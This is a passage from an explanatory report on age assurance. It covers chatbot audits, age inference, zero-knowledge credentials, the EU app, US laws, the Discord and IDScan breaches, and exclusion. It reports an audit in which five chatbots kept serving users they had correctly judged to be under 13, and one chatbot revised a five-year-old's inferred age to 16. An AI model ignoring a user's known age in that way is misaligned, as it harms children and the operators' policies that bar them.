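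### Five chatbots that recognised children and carried on

People tell chatbots so much about themselves that conversation might seem better evidence of age than viewing history. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), the first audit of whether chatbots use that evidence to keep children out, tested ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity between December 2025 and January 2026. All five companies' policies barred children under 13, although Google allowed them to use Gemini through parent-supervised accounts.

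The researchers wrote prompts for imaginary children aged 5, 7, 9 and 11. For each age, five prompts stated the age or gave a birthday or school grade, and six others contained only clues, based on school curricula and age ratings for games and television. The spelling matched the age, so the five-year-old typed "i lik pepa pig". They also wrote clues for teenagers and adults for comparison.

Some chats tested a single prompt. A script entered the prompt, asked the chatbot to guess the user's age, and then requested a short poem about dogs to see whether the chatbot would still respond. Longer chats went through all the clues and then all the explicit statements, asking for a guess after each one. The team ran every chat three times on each chatbot, for 1,050 experiments and 4,890 exchanges in total.

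A guess counted as correct for the children if it was under 13:

| Child's age | After one clue | After six clues | After one explicit statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| 7 | 16% | 47% | 92% |
| 9 | 6% | 47% | 95% |
| 11 | 3% | 7% | 96% |
| All | 19% | 42% | 93% |

In the longer chats, accuracy after explicit statements reached 99%. The rise from 19% to 42% shows that the chatbots could combine clues, but after six clues they recognised the 11-year-old in only one chat out of 15. Much of the success with the five-year-old may come from the spelling. An 11-year-old who writes normally and asks about unicellular organisms looks a lot like a teenager. Children aged 11 and 12 also seem more likely than five-year-olds to be typing to a chatbot.

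None of the chatbots blocked the user in any of the 720 chats with an imaginary child, even after correctly guessing that the user was under 13. In two chats, a chatbot suggested having a trusted adult around, but neither mentioned parental consent.

The researchers suspect "willful ignorance". The chatbots guessed an age more readily when the clues pointed to a teenager or adult. In one chat, ChatGPT inferred from a birthday that the user was five, then changed its answer to 16. Meta AI often used childish language from the start of a chat with a child, yet its average guess for the five-year-old stayed above 20 until the user stated an age.

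Some of this has more innocent explanations. A chatbot can copy a user's lower-case spelling and emojis without forming any view of the user's age. Developers may also have trained chatbots not to guess personal traits, and a refusal counted as a wrong answer. A chatbot that assumes everyone is an adult will score well on adults without inferring anything. None of these explains why the chatbots continued after a user had typed "i am 9 years old".

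The researchers then built their own age gate by giving Google's Gemini 3 model written instructions to keep track of the user's likely age and end the chat once it was confident that the user was under 13. The gate blocked the child in 59 of 60 short chats with an explicit statement, but in only 6 of 72 with a single clue. In the longer chats, it blocked every child before the fourth request for a guess. Acting on a guess is therefore technically easy, but scripted prompts can't show how many real 13-year-olds and adults such instructions would lock out.

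The audit's main limitation is that adults wrote the prompts, using curricula and media ratings, and no children took part. The team also used the chatbots without logging in, so it tested what a chatbot does within a single conversation, not what a company infers from an account's history. OpenAI's age prediction works on accounts, and the company was only starting to roll it out as the study ended.

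The legal consequences are uncertain too. The researchers argue that a child's statement in a chat gives the company "actual knowledge" under COPPA. In its guidance, the FTC says only that a company may have this knowledge when a child announces her age "under certain circumstances", and the researchers ask regulators to clarify this.

### Telling ChatGPT that the user is 13

A later audit, Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, did use accounts. In September 2026, its testers registered several ChatGPT accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and wrote as young adolescents. Over seven days, they entered about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework. They also said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged this and even gave the user's age correctly, but none of the accounts moved into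 the teen version or received a request to verify an age.

The language model that writes ChatGPT's replies is apparently separate from the system that sets the account's age category, so what a user says in conversation does not necessarily change the category. Moving an account to the teen category after a single sentence would restrict some adults, because people joke, write fiction and ask questions on behalf of their children. But ChatGPT could ask the user to confirm their age, and the ICO's respondents already send comparable statements to human reviewers. Common Sense Media warns that parents may take age-aware replies as a sign that teen protections are on.

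The test covered only a few accounts for one week, which is too little to estimate an error rate. Some of the accounts' activity may also have looked adult, because the testers used ChatGPT during school hours as well as afterwards, and time of day is one of OpenAI's signals. A real 13-year-old with a year of after-school chats might get a different result. Even so, OpenAI had said in January that it would default to a safer experience when it was not confident about someone's age, and it is hard to see how a week of the testers' activity could have left it confident that the users were adults.

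### Profiling minors in order to protect them

A model has to examine every user to find the minors. The ICO found that platforms generally profile all their users, sometimes including people who have not signed in, and that the data can include information about friends. Laws that restrict the profiling of minors can therefore give companies a reason to profile minors more closely. BGR's *Google Will Use AI To Determine If You're A Teen* asks what would stop Google from using the same technique to build detailed profiles of people who never agreed to a personalised service.

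Google says in *Ensuring a safer online experience for U.S. kids and teens* that its model interprets signals "already associated with a user's account". That is a fair point about data collection, but Google is using the data for a new purpose. The viewing history it kept to recommend videos now also determines which videos a person may watch. Platforms told the ICO that they use inferred ages to tailor advertising as well as safety measures. Users who don't want OpenAI to predict their age can email an objection or, if the option is available to them, verify their age by providing a selfie or an identity document instead.

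The platforms' better argument is that inferring age spares most people a document or face check. Google says it asks for verification only "when necessary". In the example of 10,000 chatbot users, only the 450 wrongly restricted adults would have a reason to prove their age, whereas a check at sign-up would involve all 9,000 adults. Inference would avoid that many checks if the model is as accurate as the example assumes, which no outsider can confirm for any of these companies.

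The ICO accepts age inference for some purposes but not as a substitute for a robust age gate on a service that bars children under 13. One of its reasons is that the service must process a child's data to discover that it should not be processing it. UK law generally requires such processing to be necessary unless the company relies on consent, and a company will struggle to show that it was necessary when it could have used a stronger check before giving the child access. By the time the service infers the child's age, the child may already have received harmful recommendations or contact from strangers. The ICO also cites Ofcom research in which most children aged 8 to 12 said that services had not asked them to prove their age.

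This argument is strongest against services that rely on a typed birth date. It is weaker if the service uses a face check, because the Australian trial found that many 12-year-olds pass as 13. Their later behaviour would then be one of the few ways left to find them. The ICO approves of profiling for that purpose if a company can show that it is necessary, proportionate and effective. The four platforms gave the ICO no error rates and very little other information on how well their models work at 13.

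## Can people prove their age without revealing who they are?

An adult with the right document and a suitable phone can prove their age without revealing who they are. Cryptography lets the phone prove that it holds an "over 18" credential without sending a name, a birth date or anything that two websites could match to the same person. But an organisation must first establish the person's age, usually from an identity document, and the later proof doesn't show whether that person is the one holding the phone. Minors benefit less, because many lack a suitable document and many of the rules that apply to them also require a parent's consent.

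### What an ordinary document check reveals

Most services that ask for a document use a simpler method, in which the user submits a photo of their ID and a selfie. An outside company compares the two faces, reads the birth date and tells the platform whether the user is old enough.

The platform learns only the result of the age check, but the company that runs the check learns the user's name, birth date and face, often an address, and which platform the user wants to join. As Rescorla and colleagues note, nothing technical stops the two from combining their records, and the user can't tell whether they have. If the hypothetical 15-year-old submits her passport to use a platform's AI characters, a company she has probably never heard of will hold a copy, at least briefly.

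*Exploring Privacy in ID-Based Age Verification Architectures* points out that the contents of the ID are not the only sensitive information. A record that someone tried to enter a particular site may reveal more than their birth date does. The company can promise to delete everything, but users have to trust that it will, and breaches of stored ID images have given them reason to doubt such promises.

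One-time age checks create more copies of a person's ID, because each new service may ask for it again. The Future of Privacy Forum contrasts them with reusable credentials, which store the result of a single check as a token, though few services yet accept one another's tokens.

Document checks are also vulnerable to fraud. The technical blog Educated Guesswork rates remote checks as moderately resistant to a fake card or a mask held up to the camera. They are much weaker against an injection attack, in which the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds in another video. The main defence is for the device to certify that the video came from its camera, which is possible in a phone app but not on a website.

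### On a server or on the phone

In a server-based design, the service or its contractor checks the user's age. It must also work out which country's or state's rules apply, which on the web it often does from the user's internet address. A virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else, can therefore defeat the system however accurate the age check is.

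In a device-based design, the phone's operating system establishes the user's age. It can then block restricted apps itself, or tell each app whether the user is in the permitted age range and let the app apply the restrictions. Blocking on the device reveals the least about the user, but it normally can't restrict individual AI features within an app. For example, a phone can block a social app, but the app needs an age signal to remove its romantic characters and keep its homework helper.

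Device-based designs also have weak points. A minor can get a device that doesn't enforce the rules, or ask an adult to set one up. Desktop computers are harder to control than phones because people can install any software on them. Rescorla and colleagues add that anyone who wants an unrestricted device must go through an age check. Knodel and colleagues worry that these designs would concentrate power in the few companies that make operating systems, which could later control access based on characteristics other than age.

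### How a phone reveals one fact

A digital credential separates the identity check from the visit to the service. An issuer, such as a government agency or a bank, checks the person's age and gives the phone a signed credential. The phone later shows the service only the part it needs, which engineers call selective disclosure. In the format that mobile driving licences and the EU's age verification app use, it works like this:

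1. The issuer lists facts about the person, such as a name, a birth date and "over 18: yes".
2. It attaches a different long random number, called a salt, to each fact and computes a hash of the two together. A hash is a short string that anyone can recompute from the same input but nobody can feasibly run backwards.
3. It signs the list of hashes with its private key. The signed data also includes an expiry date and a public key that belongs to the phone.
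4. The phone stores the facts, the salts and the signed list.
5. When a service asks for proof of age, the phone sends the signed list, the fact "over 18: yes" and the salt for that fact. It keeps the other facts and salts to itself.
6. The service hashes the fact with its salt and looks for the result in the list. If it is there, the service uses the issuer's public key to check the signature.
7. The phone also signs a random number that the service has just generated, which shows that nobody is replaying an old message.

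The salts stop the service from guessing the hidden facts. A century contains only about 36,500 birth dates, so without a salt a computer could hash them all in well under a second and see which one matched.

### The signature that links two visits

Selective disclosure hides the user's name, but companies can still track the user through the issuer's signature, a string of data unique to that credential. If the phone sends the same signature to a game and to a chatbot, the two companies can compare records and conclude that they have the same user. They could also match the list of hashes or the phone's public key.

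One remedy is to use each credential once. In the EU design, the issuer supplies a batch of about 30, each with a fresh signature, and the app deletes each one after showing it. The recommended maximum lifetime is three months, so a batch covers roughly one check every three days. That is plenty for platforms that check each account once, but it could be too little for someone who often visits restricted sites without an account. The European Commission's *Threat Model* (August 2026) acknowledges that running out of credentials could make short-term linking possible again.

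Even with single-use credentials, an issuer that secretly kept copies could match them against those a service had received and learn which named person had visited.

A zero-knowledge proof closes this gap because the phone never sends the credential. Instead, the phone proves that it holds a credential that a trusted issuer signed, that contains "over 18: yes", and whose key has signed the random number for this visit. Software expresses these checks as a fixed series of arithmetic operations, called a circuit, and the proof shows that every check passes without revealing the inputs.

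In the classic version, the phone first commits to hidden values, and the service then issues random challenges that a phone without a valid credential would probably fail. A cheat with a one in two chance of passing each challenge would have about a one in a trillion chance of passing 40. To avoid the long exchange, the phone can compute the challenges from a hash of its own commitments, which prevents it from choosing easy ones, and send everything in one message. Each proof uses fresh randomness, so two proofs from the same credential share no identifying data.

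| Method | What the service receives | Can two services link the user? | Can the issuer or checker link the user to a service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID photograph and selfie, checked by an outside company | "Old enough" or not | If the company helps them | Yes |
| Reused credential | "Over 18" and a repeated signature | Yes | If the service shares the signature |
| Single-use credential | "Over 18" and a new signature | Not from the credential | If it kept copies and the service shares the signature |
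| Zero-knowledge proof | "Over 18" and a new proof | Not from the proof | Not from the proof |

The table covers only the age check. A service can still recognise people by their accounts, cookies or internet addresses, so zero-knowledge proofs add the most privacy where people are otherwise anonymous. On any platform, though, they save users from handing over a passport.

Google developed Longfellow, the best-known system of this kind. The company announced zero-knowledge age proofs for Google Wallet in April 2025 and released the underlying code that July. Longfellow works with a type of signature that issuers and phones already use, so governments don't have to reissue credentials in a new form. Its designers reported that a phone could generate a proof in about 1.2 seconds.

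The EU specification has adopted Longfellow. According to the *Threat Model*, three external reviews in 2025 found problems that later releases fixed. Availability is the greater obstacle, because users need both a digital ID and a phone that can store it. Rescorla and colleagues found in January 2026 that most jurisdictions did not yet offer this.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that a trusted issuer signed an "over 18" statement and that the device presenting it controls the matching key, but not that the person holding the phone is the one whose age the issuer checked. The EU app requires a PIN, fingerprint or face scan before each use, but this only shows that the user can unlock the app.

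An adult can enroll with their own identity on a minor's phone. The minor then chooses the PIN and has a full batch of "over 18" proofs. The *Threat Model* also considers "attestation as a service", in which adults would earn money by enrolling other people's phones. It proposes limiting the scale of this abuse through expiry dates and a cap on how many batches one person can obtain. When a website on one device requests proof from a phone, the preferred method also uses Bluetooth to confirm that the two devices are close together. This prevents a stranger in another city from approving the request, but not an older brother in the same room. The Commission rejected scanning the user's face at every check as a disproportionate invasion of privacy.

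The service must also trust the issuer. A careless issuer might accept a forged passport, and a thief who stole an issuer's signing key could produce genuine-looking proofs for anyone. The EU system doesn't require a way to cancel individual credentials, so forged ones could circulate for up to three months.

An "over 18" proof also does little to keep adults out of spaces for minors. An adult who wants to join a game's chat for 13- to 15-year-olds can decline to show one. The game would need a signed statement that the user is under 16, and few minors have one.

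People disagree about how much these problems discredit the technology. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, argued in August 2026 that the issuer of a token "could track every time that credential is used". This isn't true of the EU design, in which the service checks proofs against a stored list of trusted issuers and never contacts the issuer. The Age Verification Providers Association, an industry body, correctly replied that such tracking depends on design and governance choices, but users can't easily inspect those choices.

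EFF's concern about central control is harder to answer. If many services demand proof of age, the organisations that issue it gain influence over who can use the internet, even if they never learn which sites anyone visits. *The limits of zero-knowledge for age-verification*, by Celi, Den Hartog and Haddadi, likewise warns that credentials from central authorities can exclude people and create new points of control. The technology also doesn't stop a service from asking for more than an age. In an earlier article, EFF noted that places without comprehensive privacy laws put few limits on what a service may ask the holder of a digital ID to reveal.

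### The EU's app

The European Commission presented its age verification app in April 2026. The Commission publishes the specifications and open-source code, and each member state adapts them and appoints issuers of the age credential. According to the Commission's *How It Works*, people can enrol with a national electronic ID, by scanning a passport or identity card, at a counter such as a post office, or through an app that has already identified them, such as a banking app. The credential can cover different age thresholds, such as 15 or 18.

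Within hours of the launch, the security consultant Paul Moore showed that the app protected its PIN poorly and that an attacker could switch off its biometric check, as heise online's *EU age verification app* reports. The French hacker Baptiste Robert confirmed the findings. Moore also found that the app stored sensitive data, including photographs, unencrypted on the phone. The Commission said that a version released on 17 April fixed this, according to TechRadar's *The EU's age verification app has a privacy problem*.

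In July, Moore bypassed a newer version with a Chrome extension, according to TechRadar's *First your age, next your identity*. EFF describes an extension that made the system accept the same "over-18" token repeatedly, which single-use credentials are supposed to prevent. EFF also reported in August that zero-knowledge proofs worked only in a closed demonstration version. That month the Commission revised the specification to make these proofs the mandatory method, with ordinary single-use credentials as a fallback, according to the European Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint*.

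None of these flaws breaks the mathematics of the proofs. The Commission describes the public code as a reference implementation that is not ready for production, and leaves much of the security work to the national versions. The *Threat Model* rates the remaining risk as medium for nine of its 24 threats and lower for the rest, but these ratings depend on each country having done that work properly. Publishing a reference implementation for countries to secure is a reasonable way to develop software, but it fits less well with the Commission's public claim, in *Commission sets out a common approach for EU-wide Age Verification technologies* (2026), that the solution "guarantees full anonymity".

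The European Commission recommended that member states make such tools available to everyone by the end of 2026. In November, it still listed seven countries as piloting the app within their national digital wallets: Cyprus, Denmark, France, Greece, Ireland, Italy and Spain. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that 24 of the 27 member states would miss the deadline for offering these wallets, which will hold many kinds of official credential.

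The app may soon matter more because the Kids Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September, would rely on it for enforcement. The act would ban children under 13 from social media and require parent-supervised accounts until 15, according to Reuters' *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (2026). It would also extend age checks to app stores, games and AI services, according to Burt's *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* (2026). Member states and the European Parliament must still approve the proposal.

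### Age signals from Apple and Google

Apple and Google have each built a simpler system that needs no zero-knowledge proof. Apple's Declared Age Range tool lets an app check whether the user is above or below particular ages. The app receives a range, such as 13 to 15, instead of a birth date. For a child's account in a family group, a parent can decide whether the phone shares the range. Google's Play Age Signals tool, built for places with app-store age laws, returns an age band and can also report whether a parent supervises the account or has approved the app.

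An app learns little from these signals beyond the user's age band. But Apple or Google already knows who owns the account and which apps are on the phone, so the user is anonymous only to the app.

The signals are also only as accurate as the evidence behind them. Every app that relies on the signal gets the correct age if a parent entered the right birth date when setting up a child's phone, but a false one if a 15-year-old set up her own phone and claimed to be 19. A family tablet may also report the parent's age while a child is talking to a chatbot.

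### Laws for app stores and operating systems

Several US states have decided that the companies behind phones and app stores should establish users' ages. California's approach differs sharply from that of Utah and Texas:

| | California AB 1043 | Utah SB 142 and Texas SB 2420 |
|---|---|---|
| Who establishes age | Operating system provider | App store |
| Evidence | Age or birth date entered when setting up the device | Verification by a commercially available or reasonable method |
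| Parent's role | Enters the age of a child who will use the device | Must consent to a minor's downloads and purchases |
| What apps receive | One of four age bands | Age category and whether a parent has consented |
| Start of main duties, as enacted | 1 January 2027 | Utah: May 2026; Texas: 1 January 2026 |

All three laws use the same age bands: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 or over. A federal judge blocked the Texas Act on 23 December 2025, shortly before it was due to take effect, and the state appealed.

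California's law amounts to age declaration, since nobody has to check what the account holder enters. It avoids collecting documents, and a parent who sets up a seven-year-old's tablet has little reason to lie. It will probably work less well for teenagers who set up their own phones. Utah and Texas require stronger evidence, but even adults who only want a weather app must verify their ages to use an app store.

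The California law requires developers to request the age signal when a user downloads and launches an app, and then treats them as having actual knowledge of the user's age range. A company that receives an "under 13" signal could therefore no longer rely on a false birth date the child typed at sign-up. If the developer has clear and convincing information of its own that the signal is wrong, it must use that information instead. This might apply to the developer of a chatbot whose user has repeatedly said that she is 13, although the law doesn't mention that case. The requirement covers apps of every kind, so the developer of a calculator app would also receive a child's age range.

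Germany has put a narrower duty on the same companies. Lueks and colleagues report that its reformed youth protection rules require operating systems and app stores to build in parental controls.

### Minors without documents, and parents without proof

At a threshold of 13 or 16, minors have to prove their age, often without a driving licence or bank card. Student cards are a poor substitute because, as Knodel and colleagues note, they vary widely and often omit the birth date. A zero-knowledge proof does not help because it requires a credential that someone has already issued.

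Some of these minors could use the EU app with a passport, or by going to an in-person counter if the national issuer let staff accept other records. For the others, Rescorla and colleagues expect that parental consent or a declaration of age will often be the most practical option.

Parental consent also requires proof that the adult is the child's parent or guardian. An adult's passport proves they are over 18, but it doesn't normally name their children. A birth certificate names parents but has no photograph, so the service would have to match it to documents for both the adult and the child. It also can't show who has custody now, and it may not name a step-parent or a court-appointed guardian. Knodel and colleagues point out that the process collects data about two people, because the parent must prove their own age before anyone checks the relationship.

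US practice mostly doesn't address this question. The COPPA rule requires a method "reasonably calculated" to ensure that the person giving consent is the child's parent. Accepted methods include a card payment, questions about personal history, and an identity document matched to a selfie. These provide evidence that an adult is present or of who the adult is, but not that the adult is the child's parent, so an aunt or an older friend could pass any of them. Family groups on phones have the same weakness, although an adult who has managed a child's account for years is more likely to be the parent than someone who makes a single card payment.

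A government could in principle issue linked credentials from its register of births, so that a parent's phone could prove a connection to a particular child's account without naming either person. Both parent and child would need credentials, and the government would have to update the register to cover adoptions, custody orders and families who have moved from abroad.

European law adds a circular problem that Lueks and colleagues describe as unsolved. A company may need a parent's permission to process the data of a child below the age of digital consent, and an age check is itself data processing. The company may therefore need to know a user's age to decide whether it needs a parent's permission to check it.

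## What does age checking cost in privacy, and whom does it exclude?

How much privacy people lose in an age check depends mostly on who receives the evidence and how long they keep it. A phone that estimates age from a selfie and then deletes the image reveals very little. If a company stores scans of driving licences, a single theft can expose millions of them. Much of the privacy loss falls on adults, because a service can't find the minors among its users without assessing the adults too. Age checks also shut out some people who are old enough, mainly those without documents.

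### Where the costs arise

The costs have different causes, so a safeguard against one may do nothing about another:

| Cost | Methods most responsible | What reduces it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of sensitive data | ID photographs, selfies, behavioural records | Processing on the user's device; proofs that reveal only an age | Whoever first established the age has seen the evidence |
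| Retention | Document checks, and appeals that staff review | Deletion straight after the check | Users can't confirm the deletion |
| Breach | Any method that stores evidence centrally | Storing nothing; keeping IDs out of general-purpose systems | Thieves can intercept data during the check |
| Linking identity to activity | Checks by an outside company at the moment of access | Credentials that the issuer can't trace | Accounts, cookies and internet addresses |
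| Reuse for other purposes | Age inference; digital IDs that hold many facts | Legal limits on purpose | Outsiders can rarely detect misuse |
| Loss of anonymity | Any check that requires an ID or an account | Age signals and proofs that carry no name | People who distrust the system stay away |

Deleting data promptly doesn't stop an outside company from learning which service a user wants to enter. Lueks and colleagues consider this leak nearly impossible to prevent when the check happens at the moment of access. Storing the result on the phone avoids the leak, but a child then needs an adult's help only once to get lasting access, so the more private design is also easier to get around.

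Anonymity is hardest to preserve on sites that people normally visit without an account. Such a site can't easily recognise an adult it has already checked, especially one who uses private browsing, which discards cookies. It must either repeat the check or persuade people to open accounts, which let it record what each person views. Lueks and colleagues therefore see a risk that age checks will reduce everyone's privacy. In Germany, compulsory accounts may also conflict with a law that requires digital services to allow anonymous or pseudonymous use where feasible and reasonable.

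Companies and governments could also use age-check systems for other purposes. A platform could use the time of a check or details of the device for advertising. A government could use the same digital ID to restrict a site by nationality or residence status. Lueks and colleagues see no technical way to limit these systems to checking age, so the limits have to come from law.

Some people will not risk any link between their name and their account. EFF's *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach* (2026) mentions survivors of abuse, political dissidents and LGBTQ+ teenagers, who may leave a service or write more cautiously if they think someone could trace their posts to an ID. They may do this even when a company deletes everything, because they can't check that it has.

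### The Discord breach

In September 2025, attackers got into the customer support system of Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, and tried to extort a ransom. Some users had sent support staff photographs of government IDs to appeal decisions about their age. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) estimates that the attackers may have obtained ID photographs of about 70,000 users.

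The system also held names, usernames, email and IP addresses, messages to support staff, and limited billing details such as purchase histories. This made the theft worse because the combined data could link a pseudonymous account to a face and a legal name. According to Discord, the attackers did not get passwords, full card numbers or users' ordinary messages.

Discord's statement doesn't explain why the photographs were still there. EFF reports that Discord had routed ID uploads through its general ticketing system, which is the most likely reason. Companies tend to keep support tickets as a record of complaints, and an attached passport image stays with the ticket unless someone has set up a rule to remove it.

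The scale of the theft is disputed. The attackers claimed to have 2,185,151 photographs, according to SecurityWeek. That would be about 31 for each of the 70,000 users, so either one of the figures is probably badly wrong or the attackers counted images other than IDs. Discord blamed 5CA, its outside support contractor, but 5CA denied that its systems were involved, Cyber Daily reports. A proposed class action against Discord, *Uceta v. Discord Inc* (2025), followed on 7 October.

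Discord stopped working with 5CA and moved its age checks to specialist vendors. Discord's *Age Assurance Update FAQ* says that selfies now stay on the user's device and that vendors delete an ID after reading the age from it. If the vendors do this reliably, a similar attack on the support system would expose no archive of IDs from age checks.

Age-check data that a company promises to delete may be erased immediately or kept for days. In early 2026, Discord tested Persona, the firm that also handles ChatGPT's age appeals, on some British users. The test allowed storage for up to seven days, according to Fortune (2026), whereas Discord's *Getting Global Age Assurance Right* says that deletion is immediate in most cases. Discord decided not to continue with Persona, whose face check did not run entirely on the user's device.

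The breach also shows that the privacy of an age check depends on its appeals process. A face check that stores nothing is private for the people it accepts, but it sends everyone else to another method, often a document check.

### A larger theft of licence scans

A much bigger theft came to light on 1 September 2026. *FBI Probes Service Selling 153M+ Drivers Licenses* (Krebs, 2026) described a criminal service called Nexus that claimed to sell scans of more than 153 million driving licences from the United States and Canada, along with over 10 million identity cards. The claim looked plausible because a blank search on Nexus returned about 172 million records (about 11.5 million pages with roughly 15 results each).

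The images appeared to come from IDScan.net, a Louisiana company whose software checks identity documents. IDScan confirmed on 4 September that an intruder may have copied information from customers' accounts in its cloud. It also told search engines not to index the notice (Smalley, 2026, *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans*). *IDScan Breach Filing* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that a later filing listed 13 million affected people. One person may have several scans, but 153 million scans of 13 million people would average nearly 12 each, which seems too high.

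Smalley (2026) reports in *Canadian regulator opens probe of IDScan for allegedly violating data privacy laws* that IDScan's software is especially common in shops and hospitality, so most of the scans probably didn't come from online age checks. A bar needs to know only that a customer is old enough, yet a routine scan can leave a copy of the whole licence in a database. Online services that keep such copies take the same risk.

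### What the FTC permits

In its February 2026 COPPA policy statement, the FTC promises not to take enforcement action over data that a company collects without parental consent to determine a user's age. The promise covers age verification, estimation and inference. It applies to general-audience services and those aimed only partly at children, but services aimed primarily at children must still treat every user as a child.

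To rely on the promise, a company must:

- use and disclose the information only for determining age;
- share it only with outside firms that it has taken reasonable steps to vet, and that promise in writing to protect the information and delete it promptly;
- delete its own copy promptly after the check;
- describe the collection clearly in its privacy policy;
- use reasonable security safeguards;
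- take reasonable steps to choose a method that is likely to be reasonably accurate.

The company must also follow the rest of the COPPA rule. If a check shows that a user is 11, for example, the company needs a parent's consent before it collects other personal information.

The main privacy objection is that companies may now collect more data from children without asking a parent. The conditions set no deadline for deletion and require no outside audit. A parent may learn about a face scan only by reading the privacy policy.

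The limit on reuse is also hard to apply to age inference, because the statement doesn't explain how it applies to data that a platform already uses for something else, such as recommendations.

The statement doesn't fully protect companies either, because state attorneys general can also enforce COPPA and aren't bound by it. The FTC can also withdraw the statement, which will lapse once the agency publishes final changes to the rule on age verification.

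### People who can't pass a check

About 11% of US adults and 60% of 15- to 19-year-olds have no driving licence or similar photo ID, according to figures that Lueks and colleagues cite. Homeless people and migrants are among the adults most likely to lack documents. Even people with valid documents could have trouble, such as a French citizen living in Germany who faces a system built around German identity cards. EFF adds that a document check can reject people whose appearance doesn't match their ID.

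Age checks also require equipment that some people don't have, such as a device with a camera or a phone with particular hardware. Some older people who have the equipment will struggle with the extra step.

An age setting for a whole device describes only one of the people who share it. If a family sets its only tablet to a 10-year-old's age, the parents get a child's version of every app. Separate user profiles solve this if the device supports them and everyone remembers to switch.

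The Age Verification Providers Association (AVPA, 2026) argues that people are excluded when services offer only one method. For example, a 70-year-old without a passport can easily pass a face check, and a professional could vouch for someone who has no other option. This argument is strong for older adults but much weaker for a 19-year-old without a licence, who will nearly always fail a face check with a cut-off of 25. She would need a payment card or some other record that confirms her age.

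Alternative ways to prove age may be less private, even when they work. Lueks and colleagues describe a possible tiered system in which German citizens prove their age with a private credential, foreign visitors have to give up much more information, and some people can't get in at all.

### What people say they would accept

Most people support age checks in principle, but far fewer want to go through one. Lueks and colleagues collected surveys from several countries. In one 2023 survey, 71% of US adults favoured requiring social media users to verify their age, but in another that year, about two-thirds of Americans were not comfortable uploading a government ID to a social media company. In 2025, large majorities of British adults supported age checks, but only 37% would show proof of age for social media and 19% for a dating app.

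The most detailed comparison of methods comes from an Australian study in 2024:

| Method | Adults comfortable with it |
|---|---|
| Showing an official ID | About two-thirds |
| Face scan or voice print | About 38% |
| Sharing credit card details | About 16% |
| Tracking online activity to infer age | About 16% |

Participants of all ages were most comfortable with tokens that confirm an age and reveal nothing else. It is less clear how they ranked face scans against IDs, because Lueks and colleagues say elsewhere that people in the same study preferred facial estimation to giving an ID document. Part of the explanation may be that showing an ID feels different from handing over a copy. Fewer than 5% of Australian adults fully trusted platforms to store their information securely, and almost half did not trust them at all.

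Companies have a strong incentive to use age inference even though people like it least. It requires no action from most users, so few abandon the service during a check, and many may not notice it. Many survey respondents have also never used the methods they are asked about. Someone who objects to a face scan in a survey may accept one to avoid losing an account.

### A ranking that puts parents first

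Lueks and colleagues rank the methods by weighing effectiveness against side effects:

1. **Parental controls on the child's device.** These send no identity data to outside companies and are already widely available, but they work only if parents set them up.
2. **An age check on the device itself.** The phone estimates age from a face or reads an identity document, then tells the service only whether the user is above the threshold.
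3. **A credential in a digital wallet.** This also works on desktop computers, but it is more complex and needs strong protection against tracking, such as zero-knowledge proofs.

They advise against having an outside company check age at the moment of access because of the risk of tracking. They argue mainly that minors can circumvent intrusive methods as easily as less intrusive ones, so a small gain in reliability doesn't justify a large loss of privacy. They make an exception for material that criminal law bars minors from accessing, such as pornography. There they would require at least a credential, because parental controls give the provider no evidence that anyone checked a visitor's age.

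The claim about circumvention is too strong, but the same analysis contains a better argument for the ranking. Parental controls can stop a child from installing a VPN, and moving an Apple or Google account to another country is harder than visiting a website through a VPN. Device-based methods may therefore be both more private and harder to evade, at least on phones.

Many parents don't use parental controls, which is the weakness of putting them first. Lueks and colleagues cite one survey in which only about 47% of parents made full use of the controls on their children's smartphones, and another in which 60% of the parents who used none said they trusted their children to make good decisions. Controls can also harm teenagers who want to find LGBTQ+ support without their parents knowing. Because phone controls usually can't restrict individual AI features within an app, an age check on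 the device suits many of those features better.

Lueks and colleagues acknowledge that device-based methods give Apple and Google more market power. They want lawmakers to require specific protections, including open, publicly audited protocols and a ban on keeping data after the check. They consider general principles such as "data minimisation" too vague, because companies can claim to follow them while collecting a great deal of data.

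### The researchers' letter and the replies

Many security and privacy researchers doubt that better design is enough. By early March 2026, more than 400 academics had signed a joint statement calling for a pause in deployment until there is a scientific consensus on age checks. According to AVPA's summary, they argue that the checks would require proof of age for routine online activities, which goes beyond what people accept offline, and would create an infrastructure open to surveillance. They also argue that effective checks would need a worldwide system of trusted digital IDs, which doesn't exist, and that older people and undocumented migrants would lose access.

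AVPA replies that the researchers generalise from badly designed, centralised systems. It points out that a service can learn someone's age without learning their identity, and that separate national or industry systems can work together without a single global one. It prefers gradual deployment with evaluation to an indefinite delay that would leave minors exposed to harm.

AVPA is right that the worst designs are avoidable, but people have to use the systems that companies deploy, and Discord's ticketing system was one of them. Two of AVPA's proposals against evasion would also make checks more intrusive, because services would have to collect more information about adults. It recommends regular re-verification to discourage borrowed credentials, and suggests detecting VPN users through technical and behavioural signs.

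Regulators have generally set conditions on age checks without calling for a pause. The European Commission's guidelines for online platforms require the least intrusive method when several are comparably effective. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities requires checks to be proportionate to the risk. Lueks and colleagues take this to mean that document checks will usually be excessive for low-risk services. The FTC's conditions mainly concern deleting the data collected for age checks, keeping it secure and limiting its reuse.

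The industry also wants independent testing, audits and certification, according to Biometric Update's *AVPA, academics, advocacy groups trade letters over age assurance tech*. The main international standard, ISO/IEC 27566-1, was published in December 2025 and sets out a framework for age assurance systems and the characteristics they should have, including privacy and security. Unlike users, an auditor can inspect a vendor's deletion procedures. But the value of a certificate depends on what the auditor examined. An audit of Discord's face-check software alone would not have found the ID photographs in the company's support tickets.

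## Do age checks change what minors do?

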